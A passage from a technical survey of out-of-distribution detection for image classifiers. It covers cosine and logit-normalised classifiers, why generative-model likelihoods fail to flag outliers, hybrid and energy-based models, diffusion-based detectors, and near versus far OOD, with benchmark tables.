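They applied this test to DAREK, an earlier spline network whose error bound is zero at selected training points called knots. DAREK treats each coordinate separately, so its first-layer bound is also zero wherever every coordinate matches that of some knot. Knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2) create two fictitious ones at (−1, 2) and (1, 0). Five knots in the plane create 20, and the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The remedy is a ramp that rises with distance from the nearest real knot. The ramp replaces the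 bound wherever the ramp is higher, except very close to that knot.

| | DAREK | DAREK with ramp | Ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 84.3% | 99.5% | 44.9% | 100% |
| 100 dimensions (faces) | 96.3% | 99.9% | 52.1% | 99.6% |

These figures are for one-layer spline networks, and two-layer versions gave similar results. The ramp scores high largely because it rises with the same distance that the test uses. The ensemble's low score is also hard to interpret. In two dimensions, the reference points were five knots chosen from 1,000 training points spread over the whole area, so a model that was equally certain near all 1,000 would score poorly. The test also doesn't measure how much the uncertainty rises, so a negligible increase counts as a pass. Ataei and colleagues did not include SNGP or DUE in the comparison.

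## Bounding the logits with cosine scores and normalization

SNGP's cosine features bound its logits, so scaling an input cannot drive its confidence to 1. Smaller changes to the output layer can have the same effect. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 1 only if the gap between one class's logit and every other logit grows without limit. Any output layer that bounds the logits therefore prevents asymptotic overconfidence. Batch normalization does not bound them, because it controls activations only on the training data.

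### The cosine classifier

Leaving the offset aside, an ordinary logit is the product of three numbers: the length of the class's weight vector w_k, the length (or norm) of the feature vector φ, and the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine classifier keeps only the angle and multiplies it by a scale s:

f_k = s cos θ_k, with cos θ_k = w_k·φ / (‖w_k‖ ‖φ‖)

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no class can lead another by more than 2s, and the confidence is at most

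1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−2s))

With ten classes and s = 1, this cap is 0.45. The confidence can reach it only if nine of the weight vectors point exactly opposite to the tenth, but then those nine classes would always get identical scores. If the ten vectors are spread out evenly, the highest possible confidence is 0.25.

The cap applies to familiar images too, so the classifier would be badly underconfident on a clear picture of a dog. A larger s fixes this but makes the cap almost useless. At s = 10, a top cosine of 1 with the rest at 0 already gives a confidence of 0.9996.

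### Along a ray, confidence depends on direction

As an input is scaled up by α, its features eventually have the form αu + d. Dividing them by their length gives u/‖u‖ in the limit, so each cosine approaches a constant that depends only on the input's direction. (If u is zero, the features stop changing, and so do the cosines.) With a fixed s, the confidence therefore tends to a value below 1, but the prediction need not be close to uniform.

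Suppose there are two features and two classes, and the classes' weight vectors point along the two feature axes. Along some ray, the features are (3α, α + 4). With s = 10, the confidence is 0.5 at α = 2, where the features are equal, rises to 0.992 at α = 10, and approaches 0.998 as α grows. With s = 1, the limit would be 0.65.

### Two methods that learn the scale

Choosing s by hand is difficult, so two early methods let the network predict it for each input. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, use

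s(x) = exp(BN(w_s·φ + b_s))

where BN is batch normalization. They train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, then flag an input as an outlier if its largest cosine is low.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, start from a probability argument. A classifier estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the input is familiar:

p(class | familiar, x) = p(class and familiar | x) / p(familiar | x)

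Hsu and colleagues build each logit as a quotient, f_k = h_k(x)/g(x). They hope that h_k will behave like the probability that x both belongs to class k and comes from the training distribution, and g like the probability that x comes from the training distribution. For an outlier, these might be 0.09 and 0.1, which gives a misleading quotient of 0.9. The outlier score is therefore the largest h_k, without the division by g. Their g is a sigmoid of a batch-normalized linear function of the features, so it lies between 0 and 1. For h_k they tried inner products, negative squared distances and cosines, and found cosines the most robust. As they acknowledge, nothing guarantees that h_k and g will take on these meanings, since the network trains only on familiar images.

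Both methods bound the cosines, but their class probabilities can still approach 1 far from the training data. Far along a ray, the linear function inside s or g usually rises or falls steadily, and training does not determine which. Suppose two classes have limiting cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, and the scale of Techapanurak and colleagues grows as exp(0.5α). At α = 10 the scale is 148, so the first class's logit leads by 14.8 and its confidence is within a millionth of 1. In an ordinary network whose lead grew by 0.5 per unit of α, the confidence would be only 0.993. If the scale instead shrinks as exp(−0.5α), the prediction becomes uniform. In Generalized ODIN the scale is 1/g, which can also grow exponentially but never falls below 1. The class probabilities of either network can therefore be extremely overconfident even though the separate outlier score levels off.

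The next table shows results against SVHN for these two methods and for LogitNorm, a later method described below. Each cell gives the figure for plain training, then for the method. Generalized ODIN and the scaled cosine used a DenseNet, and LogitNorm used a Wide ResNet.

| | Generalized ODIN | Scaled cosine | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 classifier** | | | |
| AUROC | 88.1% → 98.8% | 90.3% → 99.1% | 93.5% → 98.5% |
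| FPR@95 | 59.5% → 6.0% | – | 50.3% → 8.0% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% → 95.0% | 95.1% → 94.9% | 94.8% → 94.7% |
| **CIFAR-100 classifier** | | | |
| AUROC | 78.1% → 95.9% | 77.4% → 96.9% | 78.6% → 92.5% |
| FPR@95 | 81.1% → 23.0% | – | 79.1% → 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 77.0% → 75.9% | 77.0% → 75.7% | 75.2% → 75.1% |

The Generalized ODIN results use a pixel shift borrowed from ODIN, a 2017 detector, and similar to the one added to the Mahalanobis score. Hsu and colleagues choose the size of the shift using only in-distribution images. The scaled cosine method needs no pixel shift. On a Wide ResNet, it took 0.22 seconds per batch of 128 images, compared with 0.61 for ODIN and 1.61 for the Mahalanobis score.

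The bound probably doesn't explain these gains. When Techapanurak and colleagues fixed the scale by hand, the best value they tried was 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100. At s = 32, the bound still allows confidence within 10⁻²⁶ of 1. Adding a learned scale alone to ordinary, unbounded logits raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC against resized Tiny ImageNet images from 89.2% to 95.7%, and their full method reached 97.7%. They could not fully explain why the full method works so well.

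On larger photographs, Generalized ODIN was better than ordinary confidence at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting unfamiliar objects, which is usually the more important task. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 173 types of object and tested it on sketches of the same types and on photographs of new types. Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 84.5% on the sketches, compared with 75.5% for ordinary confidence, and 69.8% on the new types, compared with 75.1%.

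### Why logits grow during training

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trace overconfidence to the loss function. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can still reduce its cross-entropy by scaling up all the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.993 without changing the ranking of the classes. They observed that the length of the logit vector kept growing during training on both house numbers and CIFAR-10 images.

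Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its length before computing the loss:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k / (τ‖f‖)) ]

Normalization fixes the length of the logit vector at 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss cannot fall below log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)), which is 0.80 for ten classes at τ = 1. This floor makes training difficult, so they use τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, where the floor is practically zero. They tuned τ on Gaussian noise, so the method does make some use of outliers.

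LogitNorm cut the average FPR@95 over six outlier sets from 49.5% to 15.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gains were uneven, with FPR@95 falling from 67.9% to 13.9% on cropped scene photographs but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on another collection of place photographs.

### LogitNorm does not normalize at test time

Wei and colleagues compute confidence on new images from the raw logits, so the normalization affects only which weights the network learns. The deployed model is an ordinary ReLU network with a linear last layer, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to it.

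The raw logits are small on real images, so the overconfidence is hidden within the pixel range. Suppose the top class's logit exceeds each of the nine others by 1.5 at scale 1, and this gap grows in proportion to the scale of the input. The confidence then rises from 0.33 at scale 1 to 0.999 at scale 6.

Small logits also make the network severely underconfident. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm's calibration error was 67% with an accuracy of 94.7%, which implies an average confidence of about 28% on familiar images. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.4%, slightly below the 0.7% of a plain network after the same correction. But correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which widens the gaps between logits and moves the network back toward overconfidence.

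A user could keep the normalization at test time. The logits would then be bounded, and along a ray the confidence would settle to a constant, as it does for a cosine classifier with a fixed scale. At τ = 0.04, however, the cap is still within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. Detection would probably suffer as well, because LogitNorm seems to work by making the logits of outliers shorter than those of familiar images:

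| CIFAR-10 classifier | Plain | Penalty on logit length | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length on CIFAR-10 | 12.80 | 1.90 | 1.48 |
| Average length on SVHN | 10.91 | 1.74 | 0.49 |
| Average AUROC, six outlier sets | 91.6% | 73.3% | 96.9% |

Penalising long logit vectors directly also shortens them, but it leaves them about equally short on both datasets, and detection gets much worse. Detection depends on the difference in length between the datasets, which normalization at test time would erase.

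### Is the length of the feature vector worth keeping?

*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) normalizes the features one layer before the logits, instead of the logits themselves. The network uses normalized features during training and when it picks a class, but computes the outlier score from the raw features. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this gave an average FPR@95 of 19.7%. Using normalized features for the score as well raised the FPR@95 to 48.7%.

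Regmi and colleagues' explanation for the result is that an unfamiliar photograph activates few of the features that the training classes rely on, so its feature vector is short. Under plain training, the relative difference in length is small, with an average of 6.16 on familiar images and 5.43 on outliers. Training with T2FNorm makes it much larger, with averages of 0.90 and 0.15.

Other work supports keeping feature length. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that feature length alone detects unseen classes well. *GEODE* (2026) found that the lengths for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images largely overlap after ordinary training but separate when training targets the length directly. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), full normalization badly degraded a score based on feature curvature on ImageNet-200, while partial normalization improved it.

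There is also evidence for discarding the length of the feature vector. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that normalizing features strongly improved a density score's performance on far-OOD data. Without normalization, it notes, a perfect picture of a cat could count as an outlier merely because its feature vector is unusually long.

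Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Softmax confidence rises with the length of the feature vector, so outliers with short features are easier to flag. Short features can mislead a distance score, however. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score accepted outliers with short features. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) propose a compromise for distance scores, dividing the features by ‖φ‖^β and choosing β from familiar data.

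Short features are a sign of unfamiliar photographs, not of distance from the training data. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) warns that unrecognizable images and adversarial attacks can also produce strong activations. An input scaled by 1,000 usually has enormous features, so a rule that treats long features as familiar accepts it. T2FNorm's class probabilities use normalized features and stay bounded, but its outlier score uses raw features, so it gives inputs far from the training data an extreme score for familiarity.

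### Re-evaluations since 2025

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests LogitNorm on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates near OOD from far OOD, and proposes a refinement, ELogitNorm. The table gives average AUROC with confidence as the score.

| | Plain | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near OOD** | | | |
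| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| **Far OOD** | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

LogitNorm improves far-OOD detection on every dataset, but it improves near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10, the dataset used most in the original experiments. *RankOOD* (2025) reports near-OOD averages for plain training and LogitNorm on the first three datasets that match these figures to two decimal places, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

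Ding and colleagues also found that LogitNorm lowered accuracy, which the 2022 results had not shown. After 200 epochs, its accuracy was 1.4 points below that of plain training on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points below on CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), which studies networks that learn new classes in stages, reports that many training methods of this kind improve detection but reduce accuracy. LogitNorm can also make other outlier scores work less well. Regmi and colleagues tested DICE, a score that drops unimportant weights from the last layer, and found an average FPR@95 of 34.5% on plain CIFAR-10 networks and 55.3% on networks trained with LogitNorm.

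Ding and colleagues attribute such problems to a form of feature collapse, in which LogitNorm's features vary in only a few directions and leave less information for other scores to use. ELogitNorm therefore divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the decision boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. It has no temperature to tune, and after 200 epochs its accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of plain training on both CIFAR datasets.

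ELogitNorm divides the logits by the average distance from an input's features to the decision boundaries. Keeping this division at test time bounds the gaps between logits, because one logit cannot rise far above the others without that distance also growing. The resulting cap on confidence depends on the learned weights, and would be 0.997 for ten classes whose weight vectors are all 8 units apart. Keeping the division also improves calibration on images like the training data. On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm's calibration error was 1.8% with the division and 26.7% without it.

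## Generative models and why likelihood fails as an outlier score

A classifier learns how labels depend on inputs, but not which inputs are common. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so researchers have long hoped that one could tell a classifier when to abstain. The argument, which Christopher Bishop made in 1994, has two premises:

1. A well-trained model has a low probability density wherever training data are rare.
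2. Outliers lie where training data are rare.

If both premises hold, outliers have low density, and a system can reject any input whose density is below a threshold. The second premise is nearly a definition of an outlier, but the first turned out to be false for images.

### House numbers get a higher likelihood than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the argument mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector of the same size. Training makes these vectors resemble samples from a standard Gaussian, whose density is N. The likelihood of an image is its density under the model:

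log p(x) = log N(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term accounts for how much f stretches volumes near x.

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN | 2.389 |
| Constant images | 0.589 |

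A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 test image. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports an AUROC of 5.5% for Glow on this pair of datasets and 6.0% for RealNVP, another flow.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the problem in two models that are not flows, a PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, and a variational autoencoder. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the likelihood order of the two datasets never reversed during training. Models trained on clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and models trained on faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. But a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. The failures occur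 when the outliers are simpler than the training images.

### A high density can hold almost no probability

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region can have a very high density and still contain almost no samples. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, is an example. Its log density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, which is highest at the centre. Each coordinate of a sample adds 1 to ‖x‖² on average, so a typical sample's log density is about 1,536 nats (natural-log units) below the centre's, and the density at the centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times as high. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Their average distance from it is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and fewer than one in ten trillion come within 50.

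Halving every coordinate of these samples, which is like lowering the contrast of a photograph, reduces ‖x‖² to about 768 and raises the log density by 1,152 nats. A density threshold that accepts the original samples therefore also accepts all the low-contrast ones.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house-number result in the same way. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around those averages. They used a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood to show that a Glow model whose volume term is the same for every image should assign a higher likelihood to the house numbers, whatever its weights. Moving all pixel values towards grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

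This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose such a test. For a single input, it amounts to flagging x if

|log p(x) − average log p of familiar data| > ε

In the Gaussian example, the log densities of samples have a standard deviation of 39 nats. With ε set to three standard deviations, the test flags both the centre and the low-contrast samples. But it accepts a vector with 55.4 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, because the vector's log density is typical even though it looks nothing like a sample.

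Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the typicality test can't detect outliers whose likelihoods are distributed like those of familiar data. They also describe it as a method for groups of inputs from the same source, and inputs rarely arrive that way in practice. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report that the test has an AUROC of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 55.8% against CIFAR-100.

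### Even a perfect density depends on the coordinates

Better models would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that even the true density can rank points in any order, depending on how the data are represented.

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the outlier. If we instead record z = x³, which contains the same information, the density of z is 2/(3x). This is 0.74 for the first point and 6.7 for the second, so the first point now looks like the outlier.

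Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can turn the density into any continuous score that stays above some positive number. With at least two dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the distribution the same. The typicality test relies on the same densities, so it has the same weakness. As they acknowledge, people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector. Their result rules out a general guarantee that density-based detection works, but it does not predict which datasets it will fail on.

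*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the optimal score if outliers are uniformly distributed. The two results are compatible because outliers that are uniformly distributed over x are not uniformly distributed over x³.

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, since a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But using a ratio requires choosing the density in the denominator, which amounts to guessing where outliers lie.

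### Flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause inside the flows. Each layer of RealNVP leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

new value = (old value + t) × exp(s)

A small network computes t and s from the unchanged part. The log-likelihood rises with the sum of the s values, but a large s also magnifies whatever is left after adding t, and large outputs are improbable under the Gaussian. The layer therefore achieves a high likelihood when −t accurately predicts the old value. In most pictures a pixel resembles its neighbours, so the layer can predict it from them without any information about what the picture shows. Pictures of house numbers contain large patches of a single colour, which makes their pixels easier to predict than those in pictures of animals and vehicles. A flow trained only on pictures of clothing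 accurately predicted the pixels of handwritten digits.

When Kirichenko and colleagues restricted the small networks so that they couldn't copy local detail, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. A flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Training on the features of an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels helped more, raising RealNVP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 6.0% to 73%.

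Flows can separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to give house numbers a low likelihood, and it did, but it gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly lower the likelihood of outliers. They prove that for any bounded density and finite training set, another density has the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at each of any finite set of outliers. The construction moves probability from the space between the training images into tiny balls around the outliers. Both densities have the same training loss, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which one the model learns.

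### Ratios, compression and intrinsic dimension

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a second, background model on randomly perturbed copies of the training data. The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the background model's density. Salehi and colleagues explain the idea by splitting an input into background and foreground. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the foreground affects the score. On a genomics benchmark, the ratio reached an AUROC of 75.5%.

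A file compressor can also serve as the background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that for models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its complexity was below −0.9. To correct for complexity, the method adds the image's compressed size in bits to log₂ p(x). Suppose a compressor needs 4.5 bits per pixel value for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.0 for a house number. With Glow's average likelihoods, the corrected scores per pixel value are about 1.0 and 0.6, so the CIFAR-10 image correctly scores higher.

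*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) uses intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data can vary locally. A circle in the plane, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Simple images have a lower intrinsic dimension than complex ones, so a model can assign very high density to the region around them even when that region contains little total probability.

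Suppose a model in three dimensions puts nearly all its probability on a sheet with standard deviation 1 in two directions and 0.00001 in the third. It puts the remaining 0.0001 of its probability on a distant line with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.00001 in the other two. The density at the centre of the line is about ten times the density at the centre of the sheet, although the model hardly ever generates a point near the line.

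Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are both high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in latent space that noticeably change the image. They compared the repairs on the same flows:

| AUROC | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 6.3% | 83.5% | 29.9% | 93.6% |
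| CIFAR-10 against faces | 39.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 65.5% |
| Clothing against digits | 7.3% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 77.1% | 30.2% | 98.7% |
| Digits against clothing | 100.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% |

The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both make detection worse in the last two rows, where plain likelihood already works. The two-threshold method avoids this, but the comparison favours it. Its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds for each false positive rate, and one option is always to ignore the dimension, so its AUROC cannot fall below that of likelihood alone. A user without examples of the outliers would have to guess which pair to use.

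### Classifiers that also model their inputs

A hybrid model classifies inputs and models their density with the same network. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, put a linear classifier on the output of a Glow flow and train both parts together by maximising

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

One pass through the network gives both the class probabilities and the exact density. If the density is below a threshold, such as the lowest density of any training example, the model replaces its prediction with the overall class frequencies.

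For a digit classifier tested on pictures of letters, this raised the average entropy from 0.13 to 2.30, almost exactly the entropy of a uniform prediction over ten classes. Test error rose only from 0.67% to 0.73%. For a house-number classifier tested on CIFAR-10, the largest λ raised entropy from 1.00 to 2.14, but test error rose from 4.3% to 7.3%. Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a flow trained on house numbers is also easier than the reverse. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rejection rule may fail when outliers have a higher likelihood than the training data.

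Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, need no invertible network. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, defines the density through the energy of an ordinary classifier's logits, the same quantity that VOS trains:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but training does not require it. Each step works as follows:

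1. Draw images from the model with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises log p(x) and adds a little noise.
2. Adjust the weights to raise log Σ_k exp(f_k) on real images and lower it on the generated ones.
3. Train the class probabilities with the usual cross-entropy.

Continuing from earlier generated images instead of starting afresh cuts computation about tenfold but makes training less stable. Training took about 36 hours on one graphics card. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. Most of this gap came from removing batch normalization, which alone reduced accuracy to 93.6%. Grathwohl and colleagues later managed to train such models with batch normalization.

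The next table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 models. The Glow here also learned from the class labels, which did not help it.

| Outliers | Glow, density | JEM, density | JEM, confidence | Wide ResNet, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7% | 67% | 89% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51% | 67% | 87% | 85% |
| CelebA faces | 53% | 75% | 79% | 62% |

JEM tends to assign lower density to outliers than to familiar images on all three outlier sets, but its confidence separates the two better on each set. On CIFAR-100, JEM lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 72.2% but made the probabilities almost perfectly calibrated on familiar images.

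### A Gaussian mixture gives a guarantee that deep models lack

JEM's logits still come from an ordinary network. Suppose two logits along some ray are −0.5α and −α. The density falls as exp(−0.5α), so a density threshold would eventually reject the input. But the gap between the logits grows by 0.5 per unit of α, so the first class's probability tends to 1. If a logit rises along the ray instead, the density rises too, and the threshold does not reject the input. Langevin sampling typically starts from uniform noise within the image range, so training does little to constrain the logits' slopes far outside that range.

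The hybrid flow replaces its prediction when the density is low, but nothing ensures that the density is low at every distant point. A density must integrate to 1, but it can do so without approaching zero far away. For example, a density on the line can consist of rectangular spikes of height 1 and width 2⁻ⁿ, one at each positive integer n. The total probability is 1, yet the density still reaches 1 arbitrarily far out.

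A mixture of Gaussians of equal width σ has no such spikes. If r is the distance from x to the nearest centre, the density is at most the peak of a single Gaussian times exp(−r²/2σ²). It is therefore below a threshold τ whenever

r > σ √(2 log(peak/τ))

For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a threshold three standard deviations below the typical log density rejects every input more than 57.5 from the centre. CCU's guarantee relies on its mixture density decaying in the same way. But the mixture's density is still highest at the centre, so it accepts the low-contrast samples that a flow would also accept.

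### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

The paradox also occurs with likelihoods computed from diffusion models. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 6.4% when they used the likelihood from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images as outliers.

A popular alternative adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This assumes that the model reconstructs images more accurately when they resemble its training data. Javid and colleagues show why outliers can instead have the smaller error. Suppose the training data lie at −1 and 1, and an outlier lies at 0. Heavy noise hides which side an input came from, so the model's best estimate is close to 0. The error is then about 1 for inputs like the training data and almost zero for the outlier.

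Their method, DUO, also measures how strongly the features inside the denoising network react to small changes in the noisy image. It takes a weighted average of this measure and the reconstruction error, with weights chosen from familiar images alone. The other recent methods in the table also measure something other than reconstruction error. GEPC checks whether the model treats rotated and flipped images consistently, DiffPathV2 follows an image's path as the noise level changes, and EigenScore measures the model's uncertainty about the clean image.

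| AUROC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Reconstruction error (2023) | 94.4% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 81.7% |
| DiffPathV2 (2025) | 81.2% | 53.5% | 48.3% | 81.0% |
| GEPC (2026) | 75.0% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 78.4% |
| EigenScore (2026) | 81.0% | 88.0% | 64.2% | 83.8% |
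| DUO (2026) | 98.6% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 89.7% |

DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. It does not have the highest AUROC in every test. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and faces as the outliers, it reaches 54.4%, compared with 88.7% for DiffPath, the predecessor of DiffPathV2.

None of these detectors uses class labels, which puts them at a disadvantage when the outliers are similar photographs of other objects. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using an ordinary classifier's confidence as the outlier score gives about 80%, compared with 65.7% for DUO. Like the Mahalanobis score, these detectors leave the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

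Likelihood has done better on some scientific data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that a diffusion model's likelihood closely followed the novelty of molecular complexes. Across eight datasets, it also correlated strongly with the performance of a separate prediction model trained on the same data. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) computes the joint likelihood of an input and a model's prediction for it. This joint likelihood correlated clearly with prediction error after 500 epochs of training but was less informative at earlier checkpoints. In medical imaging, however, diffusion likelihoods have the same limitations as those of earlier models, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025).

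## How far-away inputs differ from realistic outliers

Most of the remedies help much more with scaled noise or house numbers than with photographs of objects similar to the training classes. ACET, for example, left a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-100 almost unchanged, and adding a Gaussian process did little for colour photographs. "Far from the training data" can mean several things, and a remedy for one of them need not affect the others:

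- *Large distance in input space.* The input's values lie far outside the range of the training inputs.
- *Far OOD.* The input has ordinary values but plainly has nothing to do with the training classes.
- *Near OOD.* The input belongs to none of the classes but resembles some of them.

### A noise image, a house number and a dog

Suppose a classifier sorts small colour photographs of animals into classes that include twenty dog breeds. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between any two photographs is at most about 55.

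Uniform noise multiplied by 2,000 is at a Euclidean distance of about 64,000 from every photograph. The overconfidence theorem and the proofs of a uniform limit both concern such inputs. A picture of a house number is classed as far OOD, but it is within 55 of every training photograph. A photograph of a breed absent from the training data is near OOD, and it can be as close to a training photograph as a new picture of a familiar breed.

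A guarantee about the limit does not constrain the prediction for the house number or the dog. Any ReLU classifier can be given such a guarantee by dividing its logits by 1 + d², where d is the distance from the input to the nearest valid image. As an input is scaled up by α, the gaps between the original logits grow at most in proportion to α, while d² grows with α². The new gaps therefore shrink to zero, and the prediction becomes uniform. But d is zero for every valid image, so the new classifier makes the same predictions as the original on all photographs.

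The reverse also happens. Outlier exposure can make a classifier almost uniform on house numbers and still leave it nearly certain on scaled noise.

### Measuring how near an outlier is

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call outliers "near" if their distribution is meaningfully similar to the training distribution, and "far" if the two are unrelated. They expect near outliers to be more common in practice. For example, a medical system will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of diseases, and less often from a completely broken sensor.

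To put a number on nearness, they introduced the confusion log probability (CLP), which measures how easily classifiers mistake the outliers for a familiar class. It uses an ensemble of N classifiers that can choose the outlier classes as well as the familiar ones. For a familiar class k,

CLP_k = log [ average over outliers x of (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x) ]

where p_j(k | x) is the probability that classifier j gives to class k. If the classifiers give photographs of leopards an average probability of 0.05 of being cats, the CLP for "cat" is −3.0. If they give photographs of oranges a probability of 0.001, it is −6.9. Because the calculation needs examples of the outliers, CLP is useful for designing tests but not for detecting unknown outliers.

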